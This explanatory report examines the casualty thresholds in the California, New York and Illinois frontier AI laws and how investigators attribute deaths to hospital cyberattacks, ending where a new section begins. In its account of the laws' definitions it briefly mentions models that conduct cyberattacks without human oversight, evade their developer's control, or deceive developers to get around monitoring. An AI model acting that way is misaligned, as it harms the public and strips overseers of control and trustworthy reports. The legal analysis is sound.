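# Deaths from cyberattacks and the casualty thresholds in frontier AI laws

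## The casualty numbers in California, New York and Illinois law

A casualty threshold is the number of people killed or seriously injured at which an event, or the risk of one, meets a legal definition. California, New York and Illinois each set one in a law on frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems. These laws count a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. They give the developers of frontier models duties concerning "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if, among other conditions, a frontier model could materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people in a single incident. The incidents listed in the laws include cyberattacks.

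Authorities have publicly confirmed very few deaths as the result of a cyberattack. Anyone judging whether a past or feared attack reaches the casualty threshold therefore has almost no settled cases to compare it with, and must rely on the wording of the laws, evidence about how attacks harm people, and estimates. The wording comes first because the threshold is one of several conditions, and an attack that killed hundreds of people could still fall outside the legal definition.

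Neither California's act nor New York's defines "cyberattack", so the word must be read in its ordinary sense, as a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt, damage or take over someone else's computer systems. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays a ransom. A hospital hit by it may lose access to its records and test results. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and freezers. Locking office computers harms people by slowing or stopping a service. Attackers who reach operational technology can make the equipment itself stop or do something dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the California bill for a September hearing, described models that find and exploit weaknesses on their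 own, and hostile states and others who could use them against infrastructure such as power grids.

### The definition in California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came first, and the other two acts follow its wording. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

The definition opens with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer has to apply it before anyone has died. SB 53 sets no probability threshold for "foreseeable" or "material". A developer that puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at one in a thousand per year cannot tell from the text whether that risk is material.

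The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and that activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. Storage covers the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, from the developer's servers. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, so the harm may come through a customer. Material contribution is a looser link than sole causation, so the attackers, a hospital's weak defenses and the developer's model may all contribute to one death. SB 53 does not define "materially contribute." The next section covers how investigators decide whether an attack caused a death.

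SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the total must be more than 50, so two deaths and 49 serious injuries are enough. People who summarize the law often leave out the injuries. The committee did so in the opening of its September analysis, where it wrote of risks that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". That summary sets a much stricter test than the statute does, since a disaster usually injures more people than it kills. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury" either, and a later section discusses what it might include.

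A risk also counts as catastrophic if it involves more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, even if nobody is hurt. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of equity, such as the victim's shares, does not count. A ransomware attack can therefore qualify through property losses alone, and a developer that finds an attack poses catastrophic risk does not necessarily expect deaths.

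All the harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in conduct that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
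- evades the control of its developer or user.

The clause on cyberattacks thus covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks that human criminals direct step by step using a model, no matter how many people die.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers risk from information that anyone could already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a model with broad training and general uses, of which frontier models are the largest). The second covers risk from lawful activity of the federal government, which may include some offensive operations by the military and intelligence agencies. The third covers harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software", but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This condition matters for cyberattacks because they nearly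 always involve other software, such as the victim's own systems, scanning tools and often ready-made malware.

SB 53 repeats the definition in California's Labor Code, as part of its whistleblower protections. The number is the same, but "foundation model" replaces "frontier model." An employee who works on critical safety incidents at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company does not have to give the state an assessment of that model.

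### How 100 became 50

For part of 2025, the casualty threshold in California's SB 53 was 100. The bill was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier models. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The committee's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on July 16, describes a version of the bill in which a catastrophic risk involved death of, or serious injury to, "more than 100 people". The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the model could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight.

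In the amendments of September 5, the casualty threshold was down to 50, which widened the definition. But the definition no longer covered assistance or included the words "scheme, or course of conduct," which narrowed it. For cyberattacks, the narrowing is the larger change. The July text could have covered a gang that used a model to help it lock the computers of many hospitals over several months, if more than 100 patients died or suffered serious injury. The cyberattack clause in the final text would not cover this attack because the gang directed it. It is also unclear whether an attack lasting several months would count as one incident or many.

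SB 53 does not explain why it sets the threshold at 50 casualties. Its legislative findings refer to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as sources of catastrophic risk and to the need for timely reports, but they do not discuss the number. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways in which the bill's supporters had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, from a lower maximum fine to the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules. The list does not include the reduction from 100 casualties to 50, which broadened the bill, and the analysis does not mention it elsewhere.

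The committee did explain why the law covers these kinds of conduct. The Working Group had advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that each listed capability would once have taken expert knowledge. That is a reason for the list of capabilities, but not for any particular number of casualties. The two letters, as the committee printed them, do not address the number either. Anthropic, the AI company, wrote in support of a bill about risks of "a mass casualty incident". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the focus on large companies, the handling of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the fines.

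The casualty threshold of 50 also does not follow from the $1 billion test beside it. The casualty number fell from 100 to 50 between July and September, while the $1 billion stayed the same. Treated as equivalent, the two tests would imply $10 million per casualty in July and $20 million in September, and nobody proposes either value in these documents. A floor speech or a negotiator's memo may explain the number, but the public text of the bill and the September analysis do not. A judge or regulator trying to interpret the number by its purpose therefore has little to go on beyond the word "catastrophic".

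New York kept the threshold of 100 longer than California did. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses before California finished its own bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, according to the sponsor's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). The signed text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), used the term "critical harm" for death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damages. That casualty threshold is one lower than the "more than 100" in California's July draft. The signed act contains no findings and no explanation of its figure.

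The rest of New York's first definition, unlike California's, did not mention cyberattacks separately. An attack would have counted only as conduct by a model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had done it. The developer's activity had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. If a person intervened between that activity and the harm, the harm counted against the developer only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The current New York text replaces these causation rules with California's phrase "materially contribute". A developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible.

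Three months later, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed and replaced the whole December article. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) dates Hochul's signature to March 27, 2026, and describes the aim as closer alignment with California. The new article's definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53 nearly word for word, with the number written out as "more than fifty people". The act also moved the effective date from the ninetieth day after signing to January 1, 2027.

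New York lowered its casualty threshold, which by itself would suggest a stricter law, but it also weakened the rules tied to that threshold. The December text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the amended act has no such ban. The amended act also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

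Illinois adopted the threshold of 50 directly. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment to an existing bill, SB 315, on May 11, 2026, and the text published by the Illinois General Assembly (2026) already had "more than 50 people". The amendment replaced everything in the bill as introduced, and the Senate passed the result on May 21, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or July 7 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier Illinois bill, House Bill 3506, also published by the General Assembly, used the term "critical risk" for a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of death or serious injury to more than 100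 people.

| Text | Date | Wording | Fewest casualties that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, draft | July 2025 | more than 100 | 101 |
| California SB 53, as signed | September 2025 | more than 50 | 51 |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | December 2025 | one hundred or more | 100 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | March 2026 | more than fifty | 51 |
| Illinois SB 315, as signed | July 2026 | more than 50 | 51 |

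Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The three states' agreement is weak evidence that 50 is the right number, because they did not choose it independently. California chose it between July and September 2025, New York amended its act to match California's, and Illinois modeled its act on both.

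### What depends on the number

The casualty thresholds in the three laws determine what developers must consider and publish before any such deaths occur. None of the laws makes it an offense for a developer's model to contribute to 51 deaths, and none of the fines depends on the number of deaths.

Most of those duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California requires these developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover the company's method for defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights and its process for deciding whether to deploy a model. The company also has to publish a summary of its catastrophic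 risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. New York and Illinois have very similar requirements, and Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party.

All of these documents cover only catastrophic risk as the laws define it. Suppose a company concludes that its model, acting on its own, could shut down one hospital's computers and so contribute to five deaths. That is a grave danger, but on the casualty test alone the state laws don't require the company to assess it or publish a plan for it. The company would have to ask whether the same capability could harm more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Many companies will set lower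 internal thresholds, and SB 53 expressly allows thresholds in several tiers, but the legal obligation based on casualties begins at 51.

The casualty number also affects California's whistleblower rules. A frontier developer may not punish an employee responsible for handling critical safety incidents who tells the authorities, with reasonable cause, that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The same protection applies to reports that the company has broken the act, whatever the casualty figure.

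Once something has gone wrong, the number matters much less. The laws have a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that a developer must report to the state, and it covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. One death or one injury is enough.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results. This is the only situation to which the casualty number applies directly.
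- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. Again one person is enough.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody need be hurt.

The provisions on stolen weights and lost control refer to "bodily injury", without the word "serious", so their threshold is lower in severity as well as in number. The wording on catastrophic risk is ambiguous. It most naturally requires that more than 50 people have actually died or been seriously injured, or that damage has actually exceeded $1 billion. But neither the California nor the New York text excludes a wider reading, in which a smaller harm counts if it came from a danger that could have reached those numbers. A cautious developer will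 report under the wider reading.

In three hypothetical cases, the 50-casualty threshold does not affect whether a developer must report a cyberattack. Suppose criminals subscribe to a frontier model and direct it through an attack on a hospital, and two patients die. The developer does not have to report anything under these laws, because no one stole the weights or lost control of the model, and humans supervised the attack. If the criminals had instead stolen the weights and run the model on their own machines, the developer would have to report if the theft resulted in even one death. Human oversight would not matter, because that condition is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, not the rule on weights. If a model escaped its developer's control during internal use and disabled the hospital's network, causing one death, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control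 causing death.

Earlier drafts would have required developers to report more incidents, including some near misses. California's July text required them to report theft of or tampering with a model's weights even if no one was harmed, but the September amendments limited this to cases with a death or injury. New York's December text covered theft of weights, failures of safety controls, unauthorized use and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, so long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under the current laws, deception by a model is the only situation developers must report even if it causes no casualty or damage.

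### Deadlines, dates and penalties

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start before the developer is certain, once it has learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The difference matters when deaths emerge slowly, as they often do after an attack on a hospital. In California a company could argue that it had not discovered a catastrophic incident until the toll passed 50, while in New York and Illinois the 72 hours would start once it had enough facts to reasonably believe the toll had passed 50.

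All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not cover the supervised attack on the hospital, even while patients are in danger.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
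|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
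| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Of the three acts, only California's is in force in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois acts are law by December, but their reporting rules don't apply to developers until 2027. An attack in December 2026 would therefore create a reporting duty only in California.

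Every frontier developer has a duty to report, whatever its revenue. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large frontier developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue can't be fined under them for failing to report. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and the New York and Illinois acts give the families of people who die in an attack no right to sue.

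The public will see little of this reporting. California and New York exempt incident reports from disclosure under their public records laws. The state offices will publish anonymized summaries, with the first due from January 1 of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outside researchers will probably not learn from a developer's filing whether an attack came near 50 casualties.

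California has no scheduled review of its casualty figure. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the figure. In New York, the office that receives the reports must recommend any changes to the act that it thinks necessary, and the emergency management agency in Illinois has the same task, so either could propose a different casualty figure once it has incidents to examine.

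## Deciding whether a cyberattack caused a death

An attack that locks a hospital's computers does not injure anyone directly. It slows or changes the care of people who are already ill, and when one of them dies, the immediate cause is usually the illness. To decide whether the attack also caused the death, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the computers had kept working. That comparison involves four questions, in this order:

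1. Did the patient get later or different care than usual?
2. Did the attack cause the change, or would the hospital have been just as slow on an ordinary day?
3. Would the patient have lived with normal care?
4. How certain do the answers have to be?

Ambulance and hospital records can often show whether care was late. It is harder to judge whether timely care would have saved the patient, because doctors have to estimate this from the patient's condition and from how similar patients fare. A prosecutor needs more certainty than a hospital reviewing its own care.

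### Düsseldorf, 2020

On September 10, 2020, ransomware disabled most of the computers at Düsseldorf University Hospital in western Germany. *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken* (Teichmann, 2025), a peer-reviewed article on the law and ethics of attacks on hospitals, reports that the attackers entered through a flaw in remote-access software for which a fix had existed since January. Doctors lost access to patient records and laboratory data, and the hospital postponed about a hundred operations and closed its emergency department for 13 days. The ransom note was addressed to the university, not the hospital. After the authorities contacted the attackers, they dropped their demand and supplied a decryption key.

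While the department was closed, an ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal instead. She had a life-threatening aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. The longer drive, which the attack had made necessary, delayed her treatment by about an hour. The Local reported, based on the Düsseldorf hospital's disclosures, that she died shortly after admission.

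Officials at first suspected that the delay had killed her. DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported that the state's Justice Ministry had suggested this and that an inquiry into negligent homicide had opened. Prosecutors in Cologne took over the inquiry and expanded it to include computer sabotage and attempted blackmail. Christoph Hebbecker, who headed their cybercrime unit, told Fortune (2020) that they had no specific suspects. According to Teichmann, the prosecutors also examined whether the hospital was partly to blame.

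The homicide theory failed because prosecutors concluded that the woman would have died even without the delay. Markus Hartmann, Cologne's chief public prosecutor, told William Ralston, who was writing for Wired UK, that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome" and that her illness was "the sole cause of the death". *Fact check*, a Fortune newsletter (Pressman, 2020), reported the finding as a correction to the newsletter's earlier coverage.

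Teichmann gives a slightly different account, in which prosecutors closed the case because they could not prove causation with the necessary certainty. The difference matters outside a criminal court, because a looser test of causation might still count the death if prosecutors merely lacked proof, but no test would count it if the delay made no difference. Hartmann's statement is the better evidence, since he was the official responsible and made a positive finding on the medical question.

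The correction has not spread as widely as the original story. Pressman noticed that Microsoft was still citing the death in a blog post that November. About six years after the attack, *Atak na szpital to świetny biznes. I bardzo okrutny*, a commentary in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, still described time as decisive in the case. There is reason to doubt any list of cyberattack deaths that includes Düsseldorf.

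### Springhill, 2019

Teiranni Kidd gave birth to her daughter, Nicko Silar, at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, on July 17, 2019, during a ransomware attack on the hospital. The baby had severe brain injuries and died the next year, after months of intensive care elsewhere. Kidd sued while her daughter was alive, according to an Associated Press story in Claims Journal (2021), and the suit later became one for wrongful death.

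Her case depended on a chain of events. Staff normally followed the fetal heart monitor on a large screen at the nurses' station as well as in the delivery room. The complaint, as quoted in NetSec.news' *Hospital Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Ransomware-Related Death*, alleges that during the attack the readings appeared only at Kidd's bedside, so far fewer people were watching them and "safety-critical layers of redundancy" were gone. Nobody recognized that the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck. HIPAA Journal also reports an allegation that doctors and nurses, distracted by the attack, skipped tests that would have revealed it.

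The best evidence that the baby would otherwise have lived came from the obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell. *A Death Due to Ransomware*, a 2021 post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes the Wall Street Journal's reporting of her text messages to the nurse manager. Parnell wrote that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the monitor's readings, and in another message she wrote, "This was preventable." This evidence is much stronger than any in the Düsseldorf case, because the doctor who would have made the decision described what she would have done. But a doctor who might face blame has a reason to write such messages, and they do not prove that a caesarean would have come in time.

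The hospital had said publicly during the attack that it could still operate and that patients were safe. According to ABC 17 News' *Suit blames baby’s death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*, it responded to the suit by arguing that any blame lay with the doctor, who knew about the attack. The doctor denied doing anything that hurt the baby. The hospital's argument bears on whether the attack caused the change in care. The bedside monitor was still working, according to the complaint, so somebody could have read it and called for help. But a human mistake does not necessarily rule out the attack as a cause, because hospitals put the readings on a second screen so that another person can catch what the first one misses.

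Kidd also had an argument that did not rely on the monitor. She alleged that the hospital never told her how badly the attack had affected it, and that she would have gone elsewhere had she known. To win on this basis, she would have needed to show only that another hospital would probably have delivered her baby safely, not which reading somebody missed. The wrongful act would then have been the hospital's failure to tell her, which would have been dangerous because of the attack.

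Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, thought that the suit largely missed the hospital's real fault, which was letting attackers into its systems and having no robust plan for restoring them. Restoration took three weeks, and the complaint barely mentions either failing. Whether the attack caused the death depends on the comparison chosen. Kidd's lawyers compared her care with what a hospital that responded better to the same attack would have provided. A count of deaths from cyberattacks has to compare her care with what she would have received without any attack. That test is easier for the family to meet because they don't have to show that the hospital did anything wrong.

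No court publicly decided whether the attack caused the death. The parties agreed to settle on April 15, 2024, for a sum that the court documents do not disclose. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Kidd alleged in a May 16 motion that the hospital was refusing to pay. At the end of that month, Gooding (2024), writing for the software security company Socket, described the terms as still unpublished. A defendant may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement is weak evidence about causation. CCDCOE's *Springhill Medical Center ransomware attack (2019)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, treats the causal link as unproven.

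### Synnovis, 2024

Synnovis provides blood tests and other laboratory services to hospitals and doctors' surgeries in London. In June 2024 the criminal group Qilin infected its computers with ransomware, which delayed hospitals' blood results. Two large hospital trusts, public bodies that run groups of hospitals in England, postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*.

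A year later, on June 25, 2025, one of them, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust had carried out a patient safety investigation, as it usually does after such a death. Investigators found "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called this the first known case in which health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

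The trust found that the attack delayed the patient's care, but it did not show that the patient would have lived with a prompt result. Pharmacy Business noted that the trust did not identify the other factors, and without them an outsider cannot tell how much the late blood test mattered. English hospitals carry out these investigations to learn from what went wrong and leave legal liability to the courts, so the investigators did not need to estimate how likely the patient was to survive.

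Some reports claimed more than the trust did. heise online's *England* attributed the death directly to the delay, and argued that it met the health service's criterion for a serious incident, an "unexpected or avoidable death". But a death can be unexpected without being avoidable, so meeting that criterion doesn't show that faster results would have saved the patient.

### Standards of causation and "materially contribute"

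Criminal cases have the most demanding standard. Teichmann writes that a German court can convict someone of negligent homicide only if the accused breached a duty of care in the face of a foreseeable risk, was personally to blame, and created an unlawful risk that resulted in the death. The court must also consider whether the victim would have died even if the accused had acted lawfully. A hacker or hospital manager would therefore not be convicted if the patient might well have died anyway. On the published evidence, neither the Springhill nor the Synnovis case would be likely to meet this standard.

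A family suing for negligence in the United States normally has to show only that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the death. Suppose an outage multiplies the risk of death for a certain kind of patient by R. Among such patients who die during the outage, the share who would have lived without it is (R − 1)/R. That share exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2, so an outage has to more than double the risk before it is more likely than not to have caused a given death. The formula treats the patients as alike, and evidence about a particular patient can change the answer. Parnell's messages were such evidence, and gave Kidd a reasonable chance of proving that the loss of monitoring caused the death.

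None of the three AI laws names either standard or explains its own phrase, "materially contribute". A California court would probably begin with the state's jury instruction for ordinary injury cases, which describes a cause as a "substantial factor" that must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. English judges have used almost the same words as the AI laws since *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which silica dust from two sources damaged a steelworker's lungs, and only one source was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source was more than a negligible part of the total.

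Under either approach, the long wait for a blood test at King's College Hospital would probably count as a cause of death, unless the undisclosed factors made its contribution trivial. Springhill would count if the facts were as Kidd alleged. Düsseldorf would not, because the delay did not affect the outcome.

The rules on reporting smaller incidents are worded differently. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights if it "results in" death or bodily injury, and a loss of control if it causes them. The US Supreme Court interpreted similar words strictly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man died after taking heroin along with several other drugs, and medical experts called the heroin a contributing factor but could not say that he would have lived without it. The Court held that his death did not "result from" the heroin under a federal drug statute. That ruling concerned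 criminal punishment and doesn't bind a state court interpreting a reporting rule. If a court did follow it, a death like the one in London might count toward a catastrophic risk's total of more than 50 but not require an incident report, even though a single death can be enough to require one.

| Test | Düsseldorf | Springhill | Synnovis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal causation | Failed | Probably fails | Probably fails |
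| Civil negligence | Fails | Could pass; settled without a ruling | Unclear without the other factors |
| Patient safety review | Delay found, but no effect on the death | Probably passes | Passed |
| Attack "materially contributed" to the death | Fails | Passes if the allegations are true | Probably passes |
| Frontier model contributed to the attack | Fails | Fails | No evidence |

The level of certainty required also changes during an investigation. An attorney general suing for a fine would ordinarily have to prove the case on the balance of probabilities. A developer in New York or Illinois will have to act with less certainty, since a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72-hour reporting period. It might form that belief from a hospital's press statement, but King's College Hospital issued its statement a year after the attack.

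### Linking the model to the attack

Proving that an attack killed someone is not enough to meet the AI laws' definition, because a frontier model must also have contributed. None of the three cases qualifies. No model trained with 10^26 operations existed in 2019 or 2020, and the published accounts of the Synnovis attack attribute it to Qilin and mention no AI model.

Medical records cannot show whether an attacker used an AI model. The hospital's computer logs record what the intruder did, but a person and a model can leave the same traces. If the attacker used the model through the developer's service, the developer's own logs would be the best source. If the attacker ran stolen weights on private machines, the developer would have no such logs, and investigators would need to seize the machines or obtain a confession. Investigators often cannot identify the attackers at all. At Springhill,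 neither the hospital nor the authorities publicly named the group, though security researchers suspected the Ryuk gang, according to the CCDCOE.

For a cyberattack to meet the definition of catastrophic risk, investigators would also need to show that the model acted without meaningful human oversight. They would need something like a log of the whole operation that shows the model choosing its targets and next steps without a person checking them, not just a record of somebody asking a model for code.

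The developer could still argue that the attack would have happened without its model. The Düsseldorf attackers, for example, needed no frontier model to exploit a flaw that the software's users had had eight months to fix. This argument is strong when the model only supplied information that was already public, because the laws exclude that kind of risk. It is much weaker when the model carried out the intrusion itself, because someone who picks a lock has contributed to a burglary even if a dozen other people could have picked it. The outcome would depend on how a court interprets "materially contribute", and no court has ruled on that yet.

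### Deaths after stolen records

Attackers who steal records without disabling any equipment can also contribute to deaths. In August 2015, hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people, and Toronto police later said they had unconfirmed reports of two suicides connected to the leak. In Finland in 2020, a hacker blackmailed patients of the psychotherapy company Vastaamo with notes from their therapy sessions, and press reports have linked at least one suicide to the case.

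When a person dies by suicide after their stolen data is published or threatened with publication, the investigator has to ask whether the publication or threat changed their state of mind, and whether they would otherwise have lived. Messages, a note or relatives' accounts may show that the leak was on the person's mind, but they rarely show that it was decisive, because a suicide usually has several causes. Courts have also often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of responsibility. A test of material contribution is easier to meet, since the leak need not be the only cause. The AI laws do not exclude these deaths, because theft and extortion are among the acts that count if a model commits them without meaningful human oversight.

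### Why case-by-case attribution misses most deaths

Investigators only examine deaths that somebody has reason to question. King's College Hospital reviewed its patient's care because the death was unexpected. The expected death of a very ill patient may get no such review, even if a late test result hastened it. After the Synnovis attack, the health service also reviewed harm more widely, across three hospital groups, primary care in six boroughs and two mental health trusts, according to Patient Safety Learning. Few attacks lead to a review that broad.

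A cyberattack on one hospital can also harm patients at others. On October 26, 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only highest-level trauma center, diverted ambulances and canceled that day's clinic appointments because of a cyberattack, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). It mentioned no deaths in its announcements, and all its hospitals were open again by the evening. To be sure that nobody died because of the diversion, an investigator would have to trace each diverted patient to the other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe, and also check the patients already there, who may have waited longer because of the new arrivals. Teichmann notes that hospitals near the one attacked in Düsseldorf came under this kind of strain, but the public debate was about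 one woman in an ambulance.

Some harm appears much later. A patient whose appointment or operation was among the thousands postponed in London might receive a cancer diagnosis weeks late and die years afterward, when a doctor would have little reason to connect the death to the Synnovis attack.

Hospitals may also be reluctant to admit that an attack contributed to a death, since doing so may invite a lawsuit. Teichmann warns that German hospital managers could face prosecution if neglected security led to a patient's death. At Springhill, the settlement ended the dispute before any public finding. In London, the hospital withheld the other factors in the death, which the public learned of only after a year. Since then, no hospital or prosecutor appears to have publicly tied another individual death to a cyberattack in comparable detail. This could mean that such deaths are rare or that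 few people look for them.

Even with perfect investigation and complete openness, most of the deaths would go uncounted if the attack raised each patient's risk only moderately. Suppose an attack affects hospitals with 1,000 patients, 30 of whom would normally die, and the disruption raises everyone's risk by 30 percent. About 39 patients die, nine more than expected, but the chance that the attack caused any one of the 39 deaths is only 9 in 39, or 23 percent. An investigator who applied the civil standard to each death, without specific evidence about individual patients, would attribute none of them to the attack. Fortune made the same point about Düsseldorf in 2020, before the prosecutor's finding: small increases in mortality add up to many lives across a whole health system. Researchers can detect such an increase only by comparing death rates in large groups of patients.

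## Estimating deaths after ransomware attacks on hospitals

Researchers compare death rates in large groups of patients to estimate excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected if the computers had kept working. They cannot observe the expected number, so they have to infer it. A hospital's own death rate in the weeks before the attack is a poor guide by itself, because death rates change with the seasons and many of the attacks came during the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers therefore also look at hospitals that were not attacked. If deaths rose by 1 per 100 patients at those hospitals and by 3 per 100 at the attacked ones over the same dates, researchers attribute the difference of 2 per 100 to the attack. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, is accurate only if death rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the attack.

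Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay applied the method to US hospitals in *Hacked to Pieces*, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in February 2026. Their national estimate of deaths from ransomware appears to be the only one that has been peer-reviewed.

### Attacks, bills and comparison hospitals

No complete official list of attacks existed, so the team built one, called the THREAT database. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describe how in an earlier working paper with the same title. They combined the breach reports that health care providers must file with the federal government, records from the cyber threat monitoring company HackNotice, and news coverage of canceled appointments, diverted ambulances and computer outages. The database lists 374 ransomware attacks on health care providers from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 74 affected hospitals, hitting 163 of 4,531 general hospitals,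 according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*.

The team then linked the attacked hospitals to Medicare claims. These are the bills hospitals send to the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Each claim records when the patient arrived and left, what the hospital did, and whether the patient left alive. The researchers had every claim for patients in traditional Medicare, where the government pays the hospital directly, but none for Medicare members in private plans.

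The researchers used what economists call an event study. They aligned the attacked hospitals by the week each discovered its attack and followed them from five weeks before to the fifth week of the attack. For each week, the model estimates how much the attacked hospitals differed from the comparison hospitals, after removing lasting differences between hospitals and anything that affected all of them in the same calendar week.

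Neprash and colleagues compared the attacked hospitals with two groups. For deaths, the main group was hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region, an area whose patients depend on the same major hospitals. The team excluded hospitals in the same region because they might have taken the attacked hospital's patients. The second group was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later, which may resemble the victims in ways that the data do not record, such as weak computer security. In the working paper, the team considered this group less suitable because so many of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021. Some summaries of the study, including one on the blog of Paubox, an email security company, mention only the second group.

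The number of patients fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). According to the working paper, ambulances brought 26 percent fewer patients to the hospitals' emergency departments, and outpatient revenue from scans and other imaging fell by 44 percent.

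### Why the study follows patients who were already in hospital

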